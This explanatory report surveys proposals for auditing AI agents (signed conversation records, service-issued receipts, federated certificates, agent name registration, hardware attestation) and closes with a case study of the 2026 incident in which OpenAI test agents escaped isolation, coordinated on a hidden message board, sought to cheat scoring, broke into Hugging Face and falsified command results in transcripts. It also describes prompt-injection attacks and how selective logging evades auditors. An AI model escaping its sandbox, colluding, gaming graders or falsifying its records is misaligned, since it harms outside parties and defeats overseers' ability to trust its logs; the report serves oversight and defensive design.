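In the first two cases, a delegation record is enough, because it shows who passed on a request that no longer fit the user's limit. In the third, the auditor needs the airline's own record of the order it received and the ticket it issued.

If an authorization record shows that the user's agent asked permission to spend $1,900 and the user clicked "approve", no agent exceeded its authority. The user's original request for a "cheap" ticket rules out a $1,900 seat, but many cheap tickets can't be canceled either, so the user has a weaker complaint about not being able to cancel.

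The comparison is harder if one party lies. The agency might produce a record of an order for business class, while the user's agent has a record of an order for economy. Each record has a valid signature, but only from the party it favors. The auditor could resolve this if the user's agent had to sign every order it sent and the agency had to keep the signed copy. The agency would then have to show an order for business class signed by the user's agent.

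Even accurate records may not show why the mistake happened. The agency's agent could have misread the order, obeyed text that an attacker had hidden in a web page, or followed the agency's instructions to sell expensive seats. To find out which, the auditor has to read what the agent read and wrote.

### Borrowed parts: SCITT and a format for conversations

For logging, Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF project that was meant for supply chains, where a buyer may want to know who made a component or a piece of software. It works as follows:

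1. The author of a statement signs it.
2. A transparency service checks whether its rules allow this author to register this kind of statement.
3. The service adds the statement to a log and returns a signed receipt, which proves that the statement is in the log.
4. The author attaches the receipt to the statement, and anyone can check the two together.

The second step lets the service keep out the kind of junk that overwhelmed PGP's keyservers. Someone still has to write the rules for agents, including who may register a record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reports that none of the SCITT group's own drafts applied the system to AI agents' tool calls as of May 2026.

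*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes the leading candidate format for recording conversations between a user and an agent. Different companies' agents store conversations differently, and the format gives auditors one structure for all of them. Each entry has a type, a time and a reference to an earlier entry. The types cover the user's messages, the model's replies, tool calls and their results, system events, and the model's written reasoning where it is available. For a programming agent, the record can also list which lines of which files the agent wrote. The recorder then signs the whole file.

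Software could search records in this form for an agent that used a tool without permission or wrote one thing in its reasoning and did another. Birkholz and colleagues also hope to detect agents that perform differently in tests than in real use. The reasoning entries warrant some caution, because a model's written reasoning may not have caused its action.

Their first goal is to assure a reader that the recording matches the actual conversation. The signature alone cannot do this, because the recorder may have left out an entry before signing.

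### One log for each agent

*The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026), a draft whose author gives a project role instead of a name, describes a simpler arrangement. Each agent has its own log at a registry. Every entry contains the hash of the previous one, and every five minutes the registry signs a summary of the log. Independent witnesses countersign the summary and publish it where the registry has no write access.

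When A's agent applies to C, it can bring a dossier, a file with its keys, its logged history and other parties' signed statements about it. C can check the file offline. The result is one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What C has established |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | The proofs are valid, and a witness C already knew has confirmed that this log continues one it saw earlier |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | The proofs are valid under a registry key C already had, but C has to trust the registry about timing |
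| Unanchored | The file is consistent, but all the keys came with it |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, or a witness contradicts the registry |

The third verdict matters because a forger can invent an agent's history, sign it with newly generated keys and send C both the history and the keys, and every signature would pass. Two outside reviewers found that the project's own checking program allowed this forgery because it accepted signatures based on keys supplied in the file. In a later review, the maintainer found that the program also accepted forged proofs for logs with more than about four billion entries.

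C also learns who holds the agent's key. If A's platform holds it, A can sign anything in the agent's name. The agent also logs a hash of its stored notes and checks at the next session that the notes still match. This would reveal whether A had edited them between sessions, but not whether they were true in the first place.

Others can register signed statements about the agent, and anyone who registers a dispute has to state what would lead them to withdraw it. The registry is not allowed to turn these statements into a reputation score. This avoids the meaningless averages on ERC-8004, but C has to read and weigh the statements itself.

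The maintainer reports that a registry runs this system for more than 600 agents. As of August 2026, no outsider had built a checking program from the written specification alone, which is the project's own test of whether the specification is complete.

### Drafts, a refusal and a session in San Francisco

These agent documents are Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

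*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a Birds of a Feather session, an IETF meeting to discuss a possible new working group, on auditing agents in May 2026. Fossati (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, said the proposal seemed to overlap considerably with the work of existing groups. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and no reason appears in the request's public history. The subject of AI agents was evidently not the obstacle, because three of the five such sessions held that month concerned communication and coordination between agents (IETF, 2026).

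The auditing session took place at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The IETF scheduled 90 minutes and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Speakers were to describe uses for individuals, for companies that rent cloud computers, and for audio and text conversations. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of what a working group should do and ten minutes for formal questions to the participants, but it does not record their answers. A working group would still need approval from the IETF's leadership after the session.

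### What a complete-looking log can leave out

Suppose A's agent does five things on Monday and records four of them:

| What the agent did | Position in its log |
|---|---|
| Compared prices | 1 |
| Bought a printer | 2 |
| Sent 4,000 malformed requests to B | none |
| Bought paper | 3 |
| Wrote a summary for the customer | 4 |

The log numbers entries as they arrive, so it has no gap, and each entry contains the correct hash of the one before it. The witnesses have countersigned the log, and the proofs show that nobody has deleted or changed anything, but C still doesn't learn about the malformed requests.

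The receipts in 1F916 Maintainer's system expose a different omission, the registry's failure to add an entry after the agent has submitted it and received a receipt. The agent can publish that receipt as evidence against the registry. The system issues no receipt for an entry the agent never submits.

Fast logging at least prevents the operator from fabricating a convincing history later. If A waits until June to write a flattering history of March, the witnesses' records will show that the entries arrived in June. To benefit from omission, A has to leave out bad events as they happen. This is easy if A controls both the agent and its recorder, and the recorder can apply the same filter every day.

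Evidence of the missing event has to come from someone else who saw it, and in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design it comes from the service's own record. B's record would show the 4,000 requests, and the auditor would notice that A's log omits them. But a service may refuse to make a record, and they acknowledge that their architecture does not solve this problem. The architecture also does not help if everyone involved colludes.

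### How the receiving service can sign a receipt

Figuera proposes Sello, a system in which every service that an agent uses signs a receipt for what it observed. Figuera compares it to Apple's AirTags, small trackers with no internet connection. Strangers' iPhones detect a nearby tag and send its owner an encrypted report, so the tag does not have to report its own location.

The system separates an agent's owner, whom the agent serves, from the operator whose machines run it. For A's shopping agent, the owner could be one of A's customers. The process has six steps:

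1. The agent shows the service an authorization token, a signed file that serves as its pass. The pass contains the owner's public encryption key. A dishonest agent cannot insert a different key without invalidating the signature on the pass.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt that states the kind of action, the time and whether the request succeeded, failed or was refused. The receipt also contains hashes of what the agent sent and what it got back.
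4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. The service sends the result to a public transparency log, which returns proof that it has added the entry.
6. The owner later searches the log for entries that carry a hash of the pass, checks the signatures and proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

Neither the agent nor A holds the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. They also cannot remove one from the log. If the service revokes a stolen key, the owner uses the log's timestamps to decide which receipts to reject.

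Suppose the agent's own log lists three purchases, but its owner finds four receipts. The fourth receipt shows that the agent, or whoever runs it, left a purchase out of the log. A logged purchase without a receipt is harder to interpret, because the agent may have invented the purchase, the service may not have issued a receipt, or someone may have withheld the receipt from the owner.

The operator of the public log could withhold receipts. If it returns ten when twenty exist, all ten will pass every check, because each proof shows only that one entry is in the log. The owner can guard against this by downloading and searching the whole log, which takes considerable resources, or by asking services to publish to several logs. Future logs might also sign a statement that their answer to a search is complete. Each service could also number the receipts it issues for a particular pass, which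 would take fewer resources but only partly solve the problem. An owner who received numbers 1 to 6 and 8 would know to ask about number 7, but wouldn't notice if the last receipt were missing.

A search can fail even when everyone is honest. Sigstore's public log, which Figuera uses as an example, may not be searchable by a pass's hash without extra software.

Figuera's rule for counting receipts can also greatly understate an attack that floods a service with identical requests. A dishonest service could copy an old event into new receipts to make an agent look busier than it was, so the rule treats receipts as one event if they agree on the service, the pass, the action, both hashes and the second in which the action happened. If A's agent sent 4,000 identical malformed requests at 40 a second and got the same error each time, its owner would count only 100 events.

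### What Figuera tested

Figuera measured the speed of the cryptography on a laptop. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and checking one took about 0.28. At the slightly slower rate measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so the timings exclude the time needed to reach a real one. The tests also involved no attackers or working services, so they do not show how well receipts expose misconduct.

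A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the request's size, because it contains only hashes of the request and the answer. An agent that makes one request a minute would produce about 245 megabytes of receipts a year. A million such agents would produce about 245 terabytes, compared with 7 to 10 terabytes for six months of entries in Let's Encrypt's old certificate logs. One organization could store that much, but monitors would struggle to read all of it. Storing the original conversations and documents would take far more space.

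Figuera also compared Sello with seven similar projects. In most of them, the agent, its platform or a gateway under the operator's control signs the record. One project, Signet, allows the receiving service to sign its responses but does not publish them in a public log. None of the seven had all the properties Figuera looked for, although Figuera chose those properties to describe Sello.

### The service that colludes or never signs

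Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent uses is honest. A seller working with A could sign a receipt for a purchase that never happened. The owner might become suspicious if the payment company and the courier had no matching receipts, but many actions involve only one service. B could also sign false receipts to harm A, its competitor.

An agent can avoid producing evidence by using services that do not issue receipts. Figuera writes that the owner then cannot tell an idle agent from one that is busy elsewhere. Certain services could send regular signals throughout a session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. Figuera has not built this, and the agent could block the signals.

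According to Figuera, no services have adopted Sello so far. They have little reason to. The airline in the flight example would be paying to create evidence that might force it to refund a $1,900 ticket. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but no company has comparable power over everyone who sells things to agents.

Figuera sees three ways this might change. A regulator could require receipts, perhaps under the European Union's AI Act, which already requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. Payment companies could refuse to settle a purchase without one. Customers might also pay more for services that issue them. For purchases, relying on payment companies seems the most promising, because a seller wants its money and a payment company can check for a receipt before releasing it. This would not help with actions that involve no payment,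 including the 4,000 malformed requests.

Sello is also limited when strangers need to judge an agent, because B would encrypt its receipts to the agent's owner and C could not read them. If A runs the agent for itself, A is also the owner and can keep the receipts private. If the owner is A's customer, the customer has evidence against A but may not know that C needs it. Figuera suggests that services could encrypt a second copy for a regulator, who could read it without the owner's consent. Until somebody builds that, the receipts mostly protect customers from their own agents and operators, and B would have to send C a separate complaint.

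### Records that also trace people

A trail from a user's request to an agent's last action is useful to a data broker, an employer or a stalker for the same reasons it is useful to an auditor. Flanagan points out that a record of someone's visits to airline websites reveals much less than their instructions to an agent, which may include a budget, a medical need and the purpose of the trip. The auditing architecture is designed to record those instructions and link them to everything that follows.

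Signed records can reveal private information even when their text is hidden. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the shared context alone can reveal who took part earlier in a task, roughly how large the task was and how the work was divided. In Sello, anyone can see which service signed a receipt and the hash of the agent's pass. If an agent used one pass for a clinic, a lawyer and a recruitment firm, an observer could see that the same unknown person had dealt with all three. Someone who obtained the pass could find all its receipts.

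There are several ways to reduce this exposure, and each takes something away from the investigator:

| Protection | What it hides | What an investigator then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log only a hash of the text | The content | The original text, from whoever kept it |
| Encrypt the text or trace identifier for a chosen auditor | The content, or the links between records | That auditor's cooperation |
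| Use a different identifier at each service | The fact that one person used several services | The list that matches the identifiers |
| Replace the list of earlier participants with a code when a request leaves a company | Who was involved before | That company's internal records |

Hashes protect well against alteration, but they can't replace the text. If A logs a hash of the instruction it gave its agent and later deletes the instruction, the hash proves that something existed, but nobody can read it. To prevent this, someone other than A would have to keep a copy, which could also leak. Short texts also need random characters added before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could hash every likely request, such as "economy, at most $300" and "economy, at most $310", until one matched.

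The last two protections leave the key evidence with the operator. That is reasonable when a customer and a seller disagree about a flight, because the customer's operator usually wants to help, but much less reasonable when A is under investigation. Encrypting the trace identifier for an independent auditor works better then, because the auditor can follow the user but the services cannot.

Selective disclosure lets the holder of a record reveal some fields and withhold others. The signer hashes each field separately, together with random characters that prevent guessing, and signs the list of hashes. The user can then show the airline the price limit without showing it the medical reason for the trip. An investigator can see that fields have been withheld and ask for them. But if A chooses which fields to reveal, it can still show the reassuring ones and resist requests for the rest.

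How much an auditor has to read depends on what they are checking. For the flight, the price limits, fare classes and approvals would be enough, without the user's reason for traveling. For the hidden instructions that A's agent posted on B, the auditor needs the actual text, because a hash or a label such as "message sent" does not show that the message was an attack. To detect several agents working together, an auditor would need to link records across many users, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

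Keeping records for longer helps investigations that start late but increases the damage from a leak. Birkholz and colleagues list minimum retention periods of six months under the AI Act, 12 months under the payment card industry's security standard, and 30 months for US federal cloud services, including time in cold storage. They recommend at least 12 months but acknowledge that implementers have to balance this against the duty to keep as little personal data as possible.

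A single auditor who could decrypt every trace could follow anyone's agents across the internet. To prevent this, two organizations could each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither could read a trace alone. This would slow investigations, and users would have to trust the two organizations not to cooperate too readily.

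## Attesting the operator and the machine: federations, name services and secure hardware

A log of an agent's actions helps C only if C can connect the agent's key to a company or a person. Several projects from 2026 try to do this, and some also try to establish which software the agent runs.

### One request through a federation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) describes a federation in which each member organization runs a certification authority for its own agents and gives the authority's public key to its partners. The members have no common authority above them, so an attacker who takes over one member's authority can't issue certificates in another member's name.

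The organizations in their test resemble universities. In one scenario, an agent at University 1 asks an agent at University 2 to record that a student has graduated. The design handles the request as follows:

1. University 1's agent signs the request and attaches a certificate from University 1's authority, which ties the agent's key to the university and to a role.
2. A program at University 2, separate from the AI model, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate belongs to the key that made it.
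3. The program checks that a partner's authority issued the certificate for its own organization, that the certificate has not expired, and that University 2 has not revoked University 1.
4. It compares the model, tools and instructions of University 2's own agent with the approved versions.
5. The agent starts work, and the program checks every attempt to use the database. Outside organizations may read records but not change them, so it refuses to mark the student as graduated.
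6. The program enters each database action it allows in a signed log that links its entries by hashes.

University 2 learns nothing from step 4 about the software at University 1. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package meant to provide this information. With it, University 1's authority can list the approved model, tools and instructions in its agent's credentials, and every request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is running. The agent's own host writes that report, so a dishonest host can claim to run the approved software.

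The researchers tested the checks, though not the released package, in a simulation of eight organizations. The attacks involved only two of them. Each of the 14 attacks had five wordings, and the researchers tried every wording three times on each of five AI models. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model for another | 0% | 100% |
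| An outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an approval that the agent has already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One organization tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| A document contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Someone combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

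Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43 to 84 percent. For three of them, the researchers ran only the decisive comparison and inferred the other results. Excluding those three, the share rose from 40 to 80 percent. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request, negligible next to the seconds a model takes to answer.

The overall figures depend on which attacks the researchers chose, and the perfect scores come from attacks that a check was designed to stop. The checks made no difference against hidden instructions because the agent reading those instructions was approved and had a valid certificate. Two of the models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93 percent of the time. All five models were small or old by late 2026, so newer ones would probably refuse more of the attacks without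 the checks.

All eight organizations ran inside one program on one computer. The program checked certificates where a request entered the federation. When the request moved on to another organization, the only entry check was whether the partner had been cut off. The simulation therefore didn't test steps 2 and 3 as University 2 would carry them out. None of the simulated organizations had its own reputation to protect, so the simulation can't show whether real members would issue certificates carefully or warn each other about a bad agent.

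If A and B belonged to such a federation, B would know that the 4,000 malformed requests came from A's agent and could cut A off. B would probably need its ordinary server logs as evidence, because the federation's log covers database actions and a malformed request may not lead to one. C keeps its own list of revoked partners, so it would still depend on B to tell it what happened. But A couldn't get around a block by giving its agent a new key, because the new certificate would also name A.

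### Agent Name Service: an agent at a web address

A federation's members have to exchange keys before their agents can deal with each other. The Agent Name Service avoids this exchange by tying each agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An ordinary web certificate shows only that the invoicing agent's operator controls its web address, which may be a lookalike of the supplier's.

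Under the draft, an operator registers a name such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which combines a version number with a domain. A registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain, much as a certificate authority does for a website. The agent gets two certificates, one for the domain and one for that version of the agent, and the authority enters the registration in a transparency log. The operator then adds a link to the log entry in the domain's DNS records. A client can check just the certificate, or also check the log if more is at stake.

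Courtney and colleagues require operators to register a new version whenever they change an agent's code or configuration. They want to catch a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. But the operator declares the version and nobody measures the software, so a supplier that doesn't register the change can keep using its old certificate. The draft leaves proving which software is running to future work.

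The domain stays the same when the agent is updated, so a complaint can stay attached to the agent across versions. If the registration authority detects that someone else has taken control of the domain, it must revoke the old registration and log the revocation. On ERC-8004, by contrast, a buyer acquires the agent's reputation along with its token.

The service also depends on the security of domain names, so the attackers who took over three countries' registries in September 2026 could have passed its domain check. One company may run both the registration authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the two collude. They suggest publishing the log's root hash on an outside ledger, which would expose later changes to the log but not a registration that was false from the start.

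In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans for the service and said users would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code and operational history were unchanged. The draft covers much less. Its registration authority only establishes an agent's identity, leaving audits and behavior to other services. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, states that applications still have to decide what another agent may do. The project joined the foundation on 10 November with 11 supporting organizations. Linux Foundation (2026) lists it among the open standards built on existing web certificates, but its specifications are still drafts.

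### Legal entity identifiers: the company behind the agent

The payment agent in the $50,000 example needs to identify the company that owns the domain. Registrations can include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international reference number for an organization. Kech, who heads GLEIF, the foundation that manages the LEI system, writes in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (2026) that regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions already use LEIs in their reporting rules.

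Anyone can copy a number, so GLEIF also has a signed version, the verifiable LEI, which lets a company prove its identity online and certify the roles of its officers. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending this chain of credentials from officers to agents. For example, a chief financial officer could sign a mandate that lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a set amount until a set date. When the agent sends an instruction, the payment company would check the chain from the company to the officer to the agent, confirm that nobody had revoked the mandate, and compare the transaction with its limits.

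The mandate is only a proposal. GLEIF has not yet defined its exact format or decided whether an agent may pass part of its authority to another agent. It also has not specified how to prove that the agent in use still has the configuration the officer approved. Kech describes one working prototype, in which a customer on a call or in a chat can check which company an agent represents.

If B's complaint included A's LEI, C could check for the same number when A's agent applies, even if A had changed its keys and domains. A swindler can still register another company, as dishonest telephone companies do, but that takes more time and leaves more traces than generating a key. Most private individuals have no LEI, so a platform that required one would shut out many people who run their own agents.

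### What secure hardware can sign

An LEI says nothing about what A's agent runs, and A's own report may be false. Remote attestation takes the report out of A's hands. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, it typically starts from a "root of trust", a component that others rely on to identify the machine. A common arrangement works like this:

1. The processor contains a secret key, and its manufacturer certifies the matching public key.
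2. As software loads into a protected part of the machine, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the values it expects from approved software.
5. The relying party reads the verifier's verdict and decides what to do.

TRACE is a standard format for putting such evidence about an agent into one signed record. In August the Linux Foundation (2026) took it over from OPAQUE, a security company that had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The example in *TRACE v0.1* describes an agent that processes payments. Its main parts would tell C the following:

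| Part of the record | What C learns | What C still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement from the processor | Which software loaded in the protected part of the machine | Whether that software has flaws |
| Hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced | Which model the record claims | Whether the hardware measured those weights |
| Hash of the policy, marked "enforce" | Which rules the software was applying | Whether the rules were sensible |
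| Hash and number of tool calls (three) | Whether a transcript that A hands over is the original | What the calls were, if A withholds the transcript |
| Verdict, "affirming" | That a named verifier accepted the evidence | Whether C would have accepted it |

The second row matters because the example names a model from Anthropic. If Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, the processor in A's machine can't have measured the weights, and C would have to trust someone's claim about which weights were used.

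*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive as saying that widespread use of TRACE would let people prove what agents "actually did". This is partly right. TRACE's sample implementation enforces policy at the point where the agent calls its tools. If the agent can reach other companies only through that point, A can't leave the 4,000 malformed requests out of the count without altering the measured software, which would change the measurement. This is an improvement over a log that A controls.

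But A could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary computer and use it to flood B with requests while the first copy kept producing clean records. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents are easy to clone, and that only a link to particular hardware can establish that there is just one. B could protect itself by refusing any request without a fresh hardware record, though few agents could supply one today. TRACE's software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many agents use it.

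C also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, the verifier, and whoever reviewed the software behind the measurement. Researchers have also published attacks that defeat the hardware's protections when the attacker has physical access to the machine, and some of these can produce attestations that look genuine. Companies usually buy this hardware to protect their data from a cloud provider, which has little reason to attack its own servers. Here C needs protection from A, who may own the machine. C could insist that A rent a machine from a reputable cloud provider, but then A would be paying the company that C relies on, as callers pay the telephone companies that sign their calls.

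### Certifying the facts before an action

Some harmful actions depend on facts that no measurement of the agent can reveal, such as whether a doctor's license is still valid. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent parties certify such facts before the agent may act. Institutions already treat people this way. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid license, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

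Under this proposal, an agent can't carry out designated high-risk actions by itself. If it wants to release new software, for example, it goes through these steps:

1. The agent declares the action to a hub, which returns a random identifier for this one release and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements that the tests passed, that two people approved the code, and that a security scan found no serious weaknesses. Each statement contains the identifier and soon expires.
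3. The hub checks the statements and applies a fixed rule to them. If one is missing or out of date, it refuses.
4. If everything is in order, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and logs the decision with the evidence.

The agent can't reuse statements from an earlier release, because they contain a different identifier. It also can't choose a lenient signer, because the hub accepts only signers whose keys it already has. A rule like this might have made the xz attack harder, because Jia Tan would have had to deceive a second reviewer or invent one.

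Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signer may be wrong or compromised, that a fact may change between the check and the action, and that an agent can divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. Collecting evidence also takes time, so the method suits a prescription much better than a web request. B could have used it once, when A's agent opened an account, by asking for an insurer's statement that A was covered for any damage, but wouldn't have used it for each of the 4,000 requests.

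Some of the facts may be confidential. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a supplier's agent that says the supplier is financially stable but can't show a manufacturer the accounts. CCTI, a British research center announced in November 2026 with a public grant of £2.4 million, wants to let the agent prove such claims without disclosing the records. A proof could tie the claim to accounts an auditor had signed. The manufacturer would still depend on the auditor to catch false accounts.

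### The case for identity first

The five approaches cover the four kinds of claim very unevenly:

| | Operator | Software | Conduct | Was it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Member organization | Receiver's own agent, and the caller's if its host is honest | Database actions at the receiving organization | Only by a few fixed rules |
| Agent Name Service | Whoever controls the domain | Version the operator declares | No | No |
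| Verifiable LEI with the proposed mandate | Registered company and responsible officer | No | Actions the agent signs | Only whether they stayed within the mandate |
| TRACE | A name for the running agent, not a verified company | Measured by hardware | Tool calls through the measured software | Only by the policy in force |
| Certified preconditions | Only if a signer certifies it | Only if a signer certifies it | Actions the hub authorizes | Only by the hub's rule |

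Identity is the most developed part, and there is a good argument for building it first. C can't use even a perfect record of the 4,000 requests if it names only a discarded key, but could use an ordinary email from B that named a registered company. A company that B can name and sue also has a reason to supervise its agent. Kech argues that companies should adopt organizational identity now because the registry already exists, while methods for identifying AI models are not yet in production. Kech's foundation would benefit, but the argument doesn't depend on using its registry.

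How useful a name is depends partly on the law. GLEIF thinks existing law can already assign responsibility for what agents do, and that the main thing missing is evidence. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. Both may be right about ordinary payments, where a company has agreed to be bound by its agent's orders. They differ more over an agent that an attacker has caused to act against its operator's wishes.

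Identity doesn't predict conduct, either, as Lingo found with its long-standing customer. Identifying the software as well is of limited help, because the same build can behave well one day and badly the next if it reads a web page with hidden instructions in between. Its certificate, LEI and hardware measurement would be the same on both days.

C could still use the measurement to answer one of its original questions, whether A has changed anything since B expelled A's agent. If the measurement is the same as before, A has not fixed the measured software, whatever it tells C. If the measurement is different, A has changed something, but C would need to test the new version to find out whether the change fixed the problem.

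## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: what investigators needed to know

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was in much the same position as platform B, except that it didn't know whose agents they were. Neither company had signed records that the other could check, so investigators had to rely on ordinary logs.

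OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal server and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for ways to cheat the scoring program. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

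### Two early warnings and a disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, but OpenAI had already received two warnings about its agents. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents that are using an internal server as a message board. They let the test continue |
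| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's staff find that agents have taken control of the server. They take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests with a fresh server, and agents soon start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shuts them out on the 13th |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming an operator |
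| July 19 | A new alert reveals agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | The two companies realize that they are investigating the same agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders of incident response did not understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Cloudflare's staff had likewise misjudged the first two reports about the false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

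### Three matching details

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, from which it could reconstruct what the intruders had done, but it could not tell who ran them or which model they used. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, messages and written reasoning. A storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 held files that the agents had put in one of its users' accounts.

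On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the truth emerged a few days later. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked for help canceling them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server.

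The server's name alone would have been weaker evidence, because intruders can route their traffic through someone else's machine, as these agents did with a computer that another company's customer was renting. Hugging Face was also lucky that OpenAI came forward, which Firm A might not have done. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible.

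### What METR could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the agents' behavior. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, four more than first planned, and agreed to answer seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists topics the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, how well OpenAI investigated it, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

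The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts. The researchers sampled messages about the attack and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and put the set's coverage at roughly 30 percent. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board.

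The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them and could check their method against only 20 exact times. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reports that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and cannot rule out that Sol lied.

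OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that, while drafting and negotiating, it kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent when METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests the researchers could speak fairly freely, but OpenAI still set the limits on what they could study.

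In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that METR received from OpenAI, an agent had falsified a command or its result. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, says this has been proved false. That may go too far, because OpenAI's graders and monitors could have used different logs from the ones METR received.

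### What signed records might have changed

Nobody had signed agent records, receipts or a shared log for this incident, so one can only infer what difference they would have made.

An agent ID would probably not have identified OpenAI, because OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet and had no reason to give them IDs for use there. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, so a signature based on those credentials would have implicated those users. Hugging Face could have required a signed statement from an operator before every upload, but this would have burdened its many human users, and agents that steal credentials can also look for signing keys.

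Receipts might have worked better, because under Figuera's design they would have gone to the users whose credentials the agents had taken. A user might have noticed an unfamiliar upload, much as a domain owner can notice a certificate they never ordered. But people who leave credentials exposed may not read their receipts. Hugging Face's receipts would also have become less trustworthy once the agents had its internal credentials.

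With a shared log, the two companies might have matched the stolen credentials a week earlier. Hugging Face could have published hashes of them on July 13, and OpenAI could have compared those hashes with the credentials that had been on its agents' message board since July 10. Credentials are usually long and random, so outsiders could not have guessed them from the hashes. A match at that point would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have prevented agents from using keys left over from the earlier activity to get further into OpenAI's systems on July 19. However, someone at OpenAI would have had to check the log before the alert on July 19 gave them a reason to.

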